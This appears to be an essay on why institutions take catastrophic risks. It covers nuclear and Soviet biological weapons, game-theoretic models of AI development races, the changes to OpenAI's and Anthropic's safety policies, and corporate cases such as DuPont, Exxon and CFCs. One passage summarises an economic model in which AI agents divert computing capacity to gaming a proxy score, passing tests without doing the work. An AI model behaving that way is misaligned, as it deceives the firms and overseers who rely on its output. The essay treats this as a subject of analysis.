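The UN Secretary-General appointed 21 experts in 2025 to examine the effects of nuclear war on climate, health, farming and economies, from the first days to decades later (UNODA, *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, 2025). The physicist Ana María Cetto chairs the panel, and Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki, is a deputy chair. Tomonaga told reporters that he hoped to show that nuclear war would annihilate humanity, The Japan Times reported. Announcing a conclusion so early could make the panel's findings easier to dismiss, especially as more than a billion people would still have food in Xia's worst case.

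Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026) describes the panel's consultation with governments, scientists and campaigners in New York in April 2026. The panel was still working in November, according to Pugwash (2026), an organisation of scientists that works on nuclear risks. It is due to report to the General Assembly in 2027. Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Weapons* (2025) records that when a member of the House of Lords asked in December 2025 whether Britain would reconsider its position, a minister repeated the government's earlier reasons.

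### The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons

Deterrence cannot explain why a state keeps a weapon that it hides from its enemies. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons, and then secretly expanded its own programme. Within about two years it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that carried out weapons research. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

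The programme endangered Soviet citizens as well as foreigners. In 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores, killing at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and President Boris Yeltsin did not admit that the military was responsible until 1992. Anthrax rarely spreads between people, but an accident with smallpox could have started an epidemic that spread far beyond the Soviet Union.

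Several groups had reasons to want the programme. Military officials suspected that the United States was cheating too, and the convention provided no inspections that could have proved them wrong. Leading biologists told the government that genetic engineering could produce new weapons, which brought money and status to a science that Stalin's government had badly damaged. Secrecy kept out people who might have objected, including many of the diplomats who defended the convention abroad.

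It also allowed parts of the same state to work against each other. The Soviet Union proposed the worldwide campaign to eradicate smallpox in 1958 and donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. Meanwhile, its military developed the virus as a weapon, which would have become more dangerous as vaccination stopped and immunity faded. Leaders who planned further ahead would not necessarily have ended the programme, because its supporters could present it as protection against a future enemy.

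President Nixon, by contrast, gave up the United States' biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed. His advisers thought the weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, while poorer countries could learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The United States thus gave up these weapons out of self-interest, without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

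### Do a few institutions create most of the danger?

Luke Kemp argues that a few powerful institutions, rather than humanity as a whole, create most catastrophic risk. Nuclear weapons fit this claim well, since the United States and Russia own the great majority of them. The Soviet biological programme fits even better, since a few agencies within one state ran it and most Soviet citizens did not know it existed.

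Kemp's claim fits natural disasters less well. Institutions don't create asteroids, and none created the 1918 influenza, which killed tens of millions of people. But Ord estimates that all natural threats together have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing an existential catastrophe, far below his estimates for nuclear war or engineered pandemics. The claim therefore suits extinction better than catastrophe in general.

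A few governments control nuclear weapons, but other countries and many voters also want them kept, and may share responsibility for the danger. Many countries without nuclear weapons rely on American protection, and voters in democracies have repeatedly elected governments that promised to keep their arsenals. Poland, Spain and Sweden, all members of NATO, abstained in the vote on the UN panel.

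When a few institutions create a danger, they can reduce it quickly if they agree to. The number of nuclear warheads has fallen by more than four-fifths since 1986, when there were about 70,000, mainly because Washington and Moscow cut their arsenals. But New START, the last treaty limiting those two arsenals, expired in February 2026, and neither government wants to make large cuts unless the other does the same.

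## What does competition do to institutions that all want to avoid a catastrophe?

Companies that build advanced AI face much the same problem as Washington and Moscow, neither of which wants to disarm alone. Each company may fear a disaster and still take more risk than it would like, because it expects a rival to do the same. "Society" here means everyone alive, except in two economic models, where it means only the people in one economy.

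### How careful teams end up taking risks

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and µ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

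A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the hostility between teams. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The model looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But a team that would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n when there are n teams, now runs an extra risk of ε. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

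s × e / µ = 1 / n, which gives s = µ / (e × n)

If this comes to 1 or more, every team takes full precautions.

With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 0.8, a rival's success is worth 0.2 to each team, so both prefer it to a disaster.

| Safety levels | First team's payoff | Second team's payoff | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| First at 0.9, second at 1 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 6 per cent |
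| Both at 0.625 (equilibrium) | 0.375 | 0.375 | 37.5 per cent |

One team gains by cutting safety slightly, which gives the other a reason to cut too. They keep cutting until neither can gain from another cut, and by then both are much worse off than when they started.

The model does not discount the future, so a longer time horizon would not make the teams safer. But if their interests broadened and e fell to 0.5, so that each team got half the benefit of a rival's success, both would choose complete safety.

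### More teams, more hostility, more information

The next table applies the same formula to other cases. A higher µ means capability matters more to the outcome and cutting corners matters less.

| Teams | Hostility (e) | Chance of disaster when µ is 1 | Chance of disaster when µ is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 37.5 per cent | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60 per cent | 20 per cent |
| 5 | 0.8 | 75 per cent | 50 per cent |

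Extra teams raise the risk of catastrophe because each team has a smaller chance of winning, and a team that will probably lose anyway gives up little by making its own AI more dangerous.

Less intuitively, information also raises the danger. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 37.5 per cent to about 63 per cent if each team knows its own capability, and to about 59 per cent if each knows both teams' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has little hope of winning safely, so it takes more risks. When everyone's capability is public, a leader with a close rival has to cut its precautions to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues find that ignorance is always safest, but they acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder for rivals to build trust and reach agreements.

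More competitors occasionally reduce the risk. If teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With µ at 5 and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams and about 1.3 per cent with five. In most other cases, merging teams makes the race safer.

### Is it really a race?

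The conclusion depends on whether a company gains by racing while its rival holds back. It may not gain if the extra danger outweighs the extra profit. Suppose a company and its rival both face these payoffs.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company holds back** | 10 | 2 |
| **Company races** | 8 | 4 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each company prefers restraint if the other restrains itself, and races only if it expects the other to race. With these payoffs, it should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. The outcome is stable if both hold back or if both race. If racing alone paid 12 instead of 8, each company would race whatever it expected its rival to do, and only an enforceable agreement could stop them.

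Outsiders can't easily tell which game AI companies are in. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down unless regulators step in, but companies could want regulation in either game.

In an assurance game, talk of a race can start one. If a company's confidence in its rival's restraint falls from 60 to 40 per cent, its best choice changes from restraint to racing, even if the rival never intended to race. Something similar happened with nuclear missiles. During the 1960 American election campaign, John F. Kennedy warned that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles, although it had only a handful. The United States then expanded its force rapidly, and the Soviet Union later did the same. But keeping quiet does not remove the danger if a rival really is racing.

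Winning might also matter less than the model assumes. Armstrong and colleagues suppose that the first powerful AI transforms the world and ends the contest. If rivals could catch up within months, coming second would be only slightly worse than winning, and e would be low. A low e may not be enough if many teams are competing. With five teams and µ at 1, e would have to fall to 0.2 before every team took full precautions. Repeated short leads could also tempt companies to cut corners before every release. And a short lead could grow if the leader's AI sped up its own research.

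### When competition makes firms safer

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that competition does not always reduce safety, since liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can change the outcome. Tsoy models the commercial value of reliability in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, using the example of travel agencies that all answer customers with the same company's language model. An agency's reputation suffers if its chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking.

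The provider of the language model first decides how much to spend on safety training, then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies decide how much safety training to add before competing for customers. Safety training lowers the cost of accidents, so a safer agency can sell more and take business from its rivals. Each agency counts that business as a gain, but much of it only moves from one agency to another. The agencies therefore spend more on safety than would maximise their total profit.

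When the firms do the safety training themselves, each one's profit is more sensitive to its costs than the industry's profit is, by a factor of

(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

Here m is the number of firms and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their products are. With five firms and γ at 0.8, the factor is about 3.7. If doubling safety training halves the cost of accidents, competition leads each firm to do about 1.9 times as much training as would be best for the industry. But adding more competitors reduces each firm's safety training, because a more crowded market leaves less profit to protect. On the same figures, each of five firms does about 20 per cent less than each of two firms would.

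The provider may still invest too little because of how it sets its fees. The agencies might all gain by paying it to invest more, but each negotiates separately and none has a reason to pay for the others' benefit.

Tsoy assumes that the agencies pay for accidents and that the provider suffers no direct loss, though he reports similar results when the provider is liable. He also assumes a single provider, which rules out a race between the companies that build the most powerful models, and he explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. His model is therefore compatible with the race model. Competition can reward firms for preventing everyday failures, which customers notice and the responsible firm pays for, without rewarding them for preventing catastrophes.

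### When every firm ignores a shared risk

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, by Gabor Pinter of the Bank for International Settlements, does include a loss that everyone shares. Firms hand computing capacity to AI agents, which value their firm's profit but also a "proxy score", such as passing a test without doing the work it is meant to measure. An agent diverts capacity from useful work until

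share of profit the firm expects to keep × profit from one more unit of useful work = score from one more unit of diverted capacity

The more capacity all agents divert, the likelier it is that a common disaster destroys part of the economy's output.

Prices limit the problem at first. When agents do less useful work, firms need fewer employees and wages fall, which makes the remaining useful work more profitable. But a higher chance of disaster lowers the profit a firm can expect to keep without changing the agent's score, so agents divert more. In one of Pinter's examples, the same economy can settle with agents diverting 3, 35 or 87 per cent of capacity. Under his formula, the chance of disaster is about 14 per cent in the first case and 99 per cent in the last.

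Private and social returns to AI capacity differ because each firm ignores its effect on wages and on the shared risk. In Pinter's numerical example, the last unit of capacity is worth 0.200 to its owner and 0.141 to society, and people would be best off with 14 per cent less capacity. Private and social returns would be equal if owners could stop their agents from diverting capacity.

Spending on checks does not necessarily close the gap between firms' interests and society's. If all firms supervise their agents more closely, wages rise and useful work becomes less profitable, which partly undoes the benefit. A small coordinated shift of money from new capacity to supervision can still help. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of human checking, so firms can profit from using unchecked AI while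 the risk falls on everyone else.

Pinter's result can reverse in an economy with two industries. Suppose device makers install more AI and produce more devices. Software becomes scarcer and its price rises, so the agents in software firms return to useful work. If that effect is strong enough, total diversion falls, which means device makers had installed too little AI to begin with. Pinter also asked leading AI models to suggest realistic values for the one-industry version. The central values they suggested implied little diversion and little added danger, though this is weak evidence about real firms.

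### What is known about real companies

The theory is more developed than the evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al.) concludes that companies that spend heavily on reducing risk may fall behind faster rivals, for example by losing customers while they run more tests. It concludes that governments may face the same trade-off if they believe other countries are less careful.

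Despite competition, AI companies still take some precautions. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most advanced models. Several added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. But there is little evidence on how well these measures work over the long term. No standard outside audit exists, and a study of earlier voluntary promises found that companies kept some much better than others.

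Experts also disagree about whether the pressures on AI companies favor caution. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, includes anonymous comments on the question. One respondent expects competition to push firms to release models even when they privately think severe harm is probable. Another expects developers to be careful because they "will want to avoid an AI Three Mile Island", a reference to the 1979 reactor accident that damaged public trust in American nuclear power. Fear of a backlash gives companies a common interest in safety, but an accident at one company would also damage its rivals' reputations. Because each company would bear only part of that damage, it has less reason to prevent an accident than the industry as a whole does.

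### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before the company releases a model that could significantly increase the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A clause added in April 2025 lets the company adjust those safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection.

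OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, so its own safeguards would achieve less. Once it has confirmed the release, it may lower its requirements only if it judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change publicly, and keeps its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom.

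Critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats from advanced AI (Fortune, 2025). The update came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews, according to The Decoder.

The conditions require OpenAI to remain safer than the rival it is responding to, but that rival could be the least careful developer. If every other company had the same clause, all of them could end up only slightly safer than the worst one. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether the extra risk was small. A terrorist who could already use one unprotected model might gain little from a second, but several companies could each make that argument in turn.

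### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy, published in 2023, said the company would pause development or release if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The company removed that promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

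In a separate statement, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened its case for asking others to act. American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the strongest protections, such as security against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to achieve.

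Anthropic kept its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. It now separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and promises a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also makes three promises that depend on its rivals:

- If it has a clear lead, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.
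- If all its leading competitors can make such a case, it will match or exceed their protection, and delay until it does.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The second promise matches how a company would behave in an assurance game. Keeping it requires evidence about what rivals are doing, and Anthropic concedes that it will often have too little information to be sure which situation it is in.

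In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have been a credible warning and might have pushed governments to act, whereas a report admitting to high risk would attract less attention. Other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They also argue that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

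The old promise was weaker than many people believed. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if a competitor was about to reach a danger threshold without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund say that the company failed to correct the impression that the promise was binding, and has lost trust as a result. But the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very burdensome measures. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

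Whether a pause by one company would help depends partly on how many rivals it has. Armstrong and colleagues do not examine this case, but their model can be extended to it. In the two-team example, suppose one team makes a binding and visible promise of complete safety. Its rival responds by raising its own safety from 0.625 to about 0.89. The chance of disaster falls from 37.5 per cent to about 7 per cent, and both teams are better off.

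With five teams, a team that makes the same promise drops out of the race almost entirely and ends up worse off. The other four still compete hard, and the chance of disaster falls only from 75 to about 69 per cent. This result supports Anthropic's view that restraint by one of many developers achieves little and puts that developer at a large disadvantage. It does not support the stronger claim that a pause could make the world less safe. That claim depends on how much safety research and influence over policy would be lost if a careful company fell behind, which the model leaves out.

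## Do companies act on global dangers they can foresee?

Competition can push a company to take a risk it would rather avoid. Many people think companies neglect global dangers simply because they look no further than the next quarter's profits. If they are right, a company that planned decades ahead would do much more to protect the world. "Society" here means everyone alive, except in one case where it means the people living near a single factory.

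### Short-sighted or selfish?

In *What Is Stock Market Short-Termism?*, Roe (2022) argues that companies cause pollution, climate change and financial crises mainly because they keep the profits while other people suffer the harm. He thinks critics are mostly wrong to blame these problems on pressure from the stock market. In the common view, investors reward companies that meet their quarterly forecasts and punish those that miss them, so managers put off anything that pays back slowly. Roe accepts that this pressure may lead companies to invest too little in their own future.

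Roe compares oil companies to people who drive to work. Drivers add to global warming because almost all the harm from any one car falls on other people, however much its driver thinks about the future. Similarly, an oil company that stopped discounting the future would still ignore most of the damage from its oil.

Oil companies plan further ahead than most companies. In slides published by ECGI, a corporate governance institute, Roe notes that ExxonMobil is planning where to get oil in the 2050s.

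Scandals can make selfish behaviour look short-sighted. Roe imagines 1,000 companies that each gain $1 million by harming outsiders. The authorities catch one, which loses $50 million. Each company's expected loss was only $50,000, so the gamble made sense for all of them, even though the one that was caught seems to have sacrificed its future for a quick profit.

Short-termism does exist. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 American finance executives, and 78 per cent said they would give up economic value to report smoother earnings. Roe says research is divided on how much damage short-termism does. After the 2008 financial crisis, for example, Kolasinski and Yang found a link between bankers' short-term pay and their banks' troubles, while Beltratti and Stulz found none. In "Looking for the Economy-Wide Impact", a chapter of his 2022 book, Roe points out that corporate research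 spending has grown faster than the economy. That counts against the claim that markets are forcing companies to cut research, but it does not show that companies spend enough on it.

Roe also accepts that an executive may allow pollution that will eventually cost the company money, if he expects to leave before anyone discovers it. Giving the executive a longer horizon would help in that case, for instance by requiring him to keep his shares for many years.

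### A poison that probably paid

The American chemical maker DuPont has had one of the best reputations of any company for long-term thinking. Yet for six decades its factory in West Virginia released PFOA, a toxic chemical used to make Teflon, into the air, the ground and the Ohio River. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) used internal documents that emerged in court to reconstruct what DuPont stood to gain by polluting.

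By 1984 DuPont knew that PFOA was toxic, that it built up in human blood, and that it had reached local drinking water. Its executives met to choose between giving up the chemical, incinerating the waste, and carrying on as before. They carried on and then more than doubled production.

The incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, or about $19 million in 1984 money. Shapira and Zingales put the harm from going without it at $369 million, counting only six diseases among the 70,000 people most exposed, so society would clearly have been better off with the incinerator.

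DuPont eventually paid a little over $1.1 billion in settlements and related costs, mostly in 2005 and 2017. Discounted at 9.8 per cent, the interest rate on short-term government debt in 1984, those payments were worth only about $100 million at the time of the meeting. For DuPont itself, the incinerator therefore made financial sense only if the company saw at least a 19 per cent chance of having to pay.

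Shapira and Zingales cannot tell what probability the executives assumed, but they doubt it was that high. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered companies a partial amnesty in 1991, it received 11,000 reports of chemical risks, four times as many as in the previous 15 years. The documents also show uncertainty. A memo of the 1984 meeting recorded a consensus that low exposure to PFOA was not a health hazard, though the memo left out important evidence.

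Roe uses this case to show that patience does not prevent pollution, but the delay before DuPont paid mattered more than he allows. Without any discounting, running the incinerator until 2013 would have cost roughly $55 million, adjusted for inflation, against $1.1 billion in later payments, so a 5 per cent chance of detection would have justified running it. Patience could therefore have changed the decision if the executives thought the chance was between 5 and 19 per cent, but not if they expected never to pay.

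### How well did Exxon predict global warming?

Exxon's scientists were warning its executives about global warming by 1977. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) examined 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by company researchers, and found 16 projections of future temperatures dating from 1977 to 2003. Company scientists modelled 12 of these, usually with outside researchers, and took the other four from other people's work.

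Supran and his colleagues compared each projection with the temperatures that followed, up to 2019 at the latest. They compared the warming per decade, but a good model can get that wrong if it assumes the wrong emissions, so they also compared how much warming each model predicted for a given increase in the heat that greenhouse gases trap. They counted a projection as accurate if its difference from the measurements was within the margin of statistical error.

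By these tests, between 63 and 83 per cent of the projections were accurate, depending on the comparison used and whether high- and low-emission versions of one forecast were counted separately. Each projection also received a skill score, on which 100 per cent is a perfect match and zero is no better than assuming no warming.

| | Exxon's projections | Academic and government models |
|---|---|---|
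| Average warming predicted per decade | 0.20°C | 0.19°C |
| Average skill score | 67 per cent | 69 per cent |
| Uncertainty in the predicted warming | ±21 per cent | ±16 per cent |

The company's public statements gave a different impression. A 1988 internal memo advised it to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. In 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that climate change was too poorly understood to make reasonable predictions. His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, because the models were "not that good". A projection that Exxon circulated to its managers in 1982 implied 1.3°C more warming at 600 parts per million than at 450.

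ExxonMobil replied that people who say "Exxon knew" have drawn the wrong conclusions. It cited a New York judge's 2019 ruling that the state had not proved the company misled investors about how it accounted for future climate costs. The judge wrote that his decision did not absolve ExxonMobil of responsibility for contributing to climate change, so the ruling does not refute the comparison between the company's research and its public statements.

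A better defence is that much of the research was never secret. Five of the 12 documents containing projections were scientific papers, and governments had equally good forecasts of their own. Two of the three researchers have advised on lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns to sell shares in those companies, but anyone can check the projections against the temperature record.

Exxon's accurate forecasts show that it could see decades ahead, though they do not reveal its motives or whether it knew how much harm the warming would do. Its foresight may even have given it more reason to resist limits on emissions, because those limits threatened decades of future sales as well as the next quarter's. The patient rulers in Robinson's model block progress for a similar reason.

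### How DuPont came to support limits on CFCs

In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Companies used these gases in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to produce them. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, but asked Congress to delay any limits for two or three years (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). In its position statement, DuPont said it had expected any damage to be gradual enough to leave time for research.

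Some companies that bought CFCs acted sooner than the producers. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans, and others followed. The United States banned most uses of CFCs in spray cans in 1978, but European companies kept selling CFCs for that purpose. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont and other American producers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market because of the American ban.

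In 1980 the EPA proposed wider limits on CFCs, and DuPont helped set up a lobby group to oppose them. The pressure for regulation then eased, because new studies predicted much less ozone loss and the Reagan administration had little interest in further rules. DuPont stopped funding its research into substitutes.

British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The next year, DuPont's scientists concluded that growing CFC production would significantly deplete the ozone layer, and in September 1986 the company publicly supported international limits. A year later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production by the end of the century.

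DuPont still did not accept a complete ban. In March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, said that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. An international panel then found that ozone was already falling over populated parts of the United States and Europe. DuPont reversed its position three weeks after Heckert's statement, as the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reported. In 1990 governments agreed to end production by 2000.

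### Why did DuPont change its mind?

DuPont credits the science for its decision to give up CFCs. In testimony in 2007, it said that it gave them up voluntarily, more than two years before governments agreed to do so. Senior managers accepted their scientists' advice within a week of the panel's report in 1988, which supports DuPont's explanation. But the more important change came in 1986, when researchers were still arguing about what had caused the ozone hole. As late as 1987, DuPont maintained that the science justified limiting production but not cutting it immediately.

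DuPont could also make money from replacements for CFCs. It expected them to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs, and few rivals had the skills to make them. At five times the price, producers could lose 60 per cent of their volume and still double their revenue. Customers could afford the increase because CFCs made up only a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. In 1988 the head of DuPont's CFC division saw an opportunity for "a billion-pound market", according to Dialogue Earth. Limits on supply would also raise the price of the remaining CFCs, as MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* explains.

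Substitutes alone cannot explain the change. DuPont had identified several by the late 1970s but shelved them because nobody would pay more for them while cheap CFCs were still available. The market for substitutes depended on governments restricting CFCs.

By 1986 DuPont's environmental manager expected strict American rules unless the industry acted first. Rules that also applied to European companies would hurt DuPont less. Suppose a company earns $30 million a year from CFCs. It would earn $10 million if only its own government restricted them, and $20 million if every government did. The company would prefer no limits. But if it sees an 80 per cent chance of national limits, its expected earnings from doing nothing are $14 million a year, less than the $20 million it would earn under international limits, so it gains by supporting an international agreement.

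Smith (1998), in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995*, rules out two other explanations for DuPont's change in CFC strategy in the 1980s. The company's CFC patents had already expired in the 1940s, and new managers did not cause the change.

The three main explanations are compatible. The ozone hole made regulation likely, and regulation would make the substitutes profitable. New evidence then led the company to move faster than the treaty required. Maxwell and Briscoe likewise conclude that the treaty needed scientific knowledge, political pressure and economic incentives.

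### Why liability fails for the largest harms

A judgment-proof company cannot pay for all the harm it might do. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, works out how this affects its spending on safety. Let x be the company's spending on safety, p(x) the chance of an accident, L the loss to the victims, and y the company's assets. Society would want the company to choose the x that minimises

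x + p(x) × L

If L is larger than y, the company instead minimises

x + p(x) × y

The size of the disaster no longer affects the company's choice. The table illustrates this for a company worth $10 billion that must pay for any accident it causes.

| Damage from the disaster | Most the company can lose | Value to the company of cutting the risk by one percentage point | Value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
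| $1 billion | $1 billion | $10 million | $10 million |
| $10 billion | $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| $100 billion | $10 billion | $100 million | $1 billion |
| $10 trillion | $10 billion | $100 million | $100 billion |

If doubling safety spending halves the chance of an accident, a company facing the $10 trillion disaster would spend only about 3 per cent of what society would want. It might also enter a business it should avoid. Shavell gives the example of a power company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

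The problem is smaller under a negligence rule, which makes a company pay only if it took too little care. A company that meets the required standard escapes liability, so it has a stronger reason to be careful. With the same relationship between spending and risk, a company worth $10 billion would meet the standard for disasters of up to $40 billion. For larger disasters, it would do better to spend less and risk bankruptcy. Courts must also know how much care is enough, which is difficult with a new technology.

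Insurance could provide more money for victims, but companies whose possible liabilities far exceed their assets have little reason to buy it. Shavell imagines somebody with $30,000 who insures against a claim of $100,000. Seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. For a company worth $10 billion facing a $10 trillion claim, the share would be 99.9 per cent. Governments can make insurance compulsory, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that this tends to make companies more careful only if insurers can observe how much care the companies take.

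### Where private cover ends

American law limits liability for nuclear accidents even when the owner could afford to pay more. Congress introduced this limit in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 to encourage private investment in nuclear power. Reactor owners now buy $500 million of private insurance, and a shared fund brings the total available to more than $16 billion, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

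Reactor owners pay into the shared fund only after an accident whose damage exceeds the private insurance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), the scheme covers 95 reactors, and owners would owe at most $24.7 million a year for each. An earlier edition put the total for each reactor at up to $165.9 million, so payment could take almost seven years. The owner of the damaged reactor owes the same as every other owner, about 1 per cent of the fund. Congress would have to decide whether to pay for any damage above the limit, and the law does not specify where the money would come from.

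Victims may still get more from the fund than they would from a bankrupt power company. No American nuclear accident has caused public damage above the first layer of insurance, not even Three Mile Island in 1979. Safety regulation, and owners' fear of losing an expensive reactor, have probably done more than liability to prevent costlier accidents. But the limit is low for a severe accident. Compensation and decontamination after the 2011 Fukushima disaster have cost Japan around $100 billion. Congress nevertheless extended the scheme in 2024 until the end of 2065, as Morgan Lewis' *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024) describes.

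Insurers have begun to limit their exposure to AI as well. In late 2025 several American insurers, including W. R. Berkley, asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurers can cover thousands of unrelated mistakes, but a fault in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. Some insurers now sell special AI policies, but these pay far too little to cover a catastrophe.

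### When a company's interest turns towards society's

DuPont refused to pay for an incinerator in 1984 and supported worldwide limits on CFCs in 1986. Its time horizon is unlikely to have changed enough in two years to explain such different choices. The incentives differed much more, as the table shows.

| | DuPont and PFOA | DuPont and CFCs | Exxon and fossil fuels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Could outsiders detect the danger?** | Hardly, because few knew the chemical was there | Yes | Yes |
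| **Did the company expect limits soon?** | Probably not | Yes, by 1986 | They were possible, but it could hope to delay them |
| **Could it profit from a safer alternative?** | No, the incinerator would only add costs | Yes, if governments restricted CFCs | Much less than from oil and gas |

The size of the threatened business probably mattered too. CFCs made up only about 2 per cent of DuPont's sales, whereas oil and gas make up most of ExxonMobil's. Maxwell and Briscoe warned in 1997 that climate policy would be harder than protecting the ozone layer, because its costs would be concentrated and its benefits widely spread. Three cases are too few to show which condition matters most, but they suggest that knowing about a danger is not enough to make a company act. Specialised AI companies resemble ExxonMobil in that the technology they warn about is most of their business.

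Even with every condition favouring action, DuPont took 14 years after Molina and Rowland's warning to decide to give up CFCs. Its interests then diverged from society's again. Some of its substitutes, called HCFCs, also damaged the ozone layer, though less than CFCs did. When environmental groups called for limits on HCFCs, DuPont told Congress to be sceptical of claims that other technologies could replace them soon. Other substitutes, called HFCs, did not damage the ozone layer but contributed to global warming. About twenty years after it gave up CFCs, DuPont supported a phase-out of HFCs too, and by then it was developing their replacements.

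## Do investors who own part of everything share society's interests?

DuPont's pollution was probably profitable because other people bore most of the harm. An investor that owned DuPont and also the farms, insurers and water companies it damaged would have borne some of that harm too. Finance scholars use the term "universal owner" for an investor so large and diversified that it owns part of nearly the whole economy. The main examples are pension funds and the funds that invest governments' savings, known as sovereign wealth funds. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares. Many universal owners have obligations decades away, so they have reason to plan far ahead as well as an unusually broad stake in the economy. "Society" here means everyone alive, except in the discussion of future people.

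Suppose a chemical maker can earn an extra $10 billion from a process that will cost others $15 billion.

| Investor | Share of the gain | Share of the harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns 1 per cent of the chemical maker only | $100 million | None | Gains $100 million |
| Owns 1 per cent of every listed company, which together suffer all the harm | $100 million | $150 million | Loses $50 million |
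| Owns 1 per cent of every listed company, but $8 billion of the harm falls outside the stock market | $100 million | $70 million | Gains $30 million |

The fund in the second row should want the process stopped, because it has the same share of the losses as of the gains. But it would not pay $60 million for a campaign to stop the process, even though listed companies would together be $5 billion better off. In the third row, the fund wants the process to continue, although society loses just as much.

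### Catastrophes and the people who manage the money

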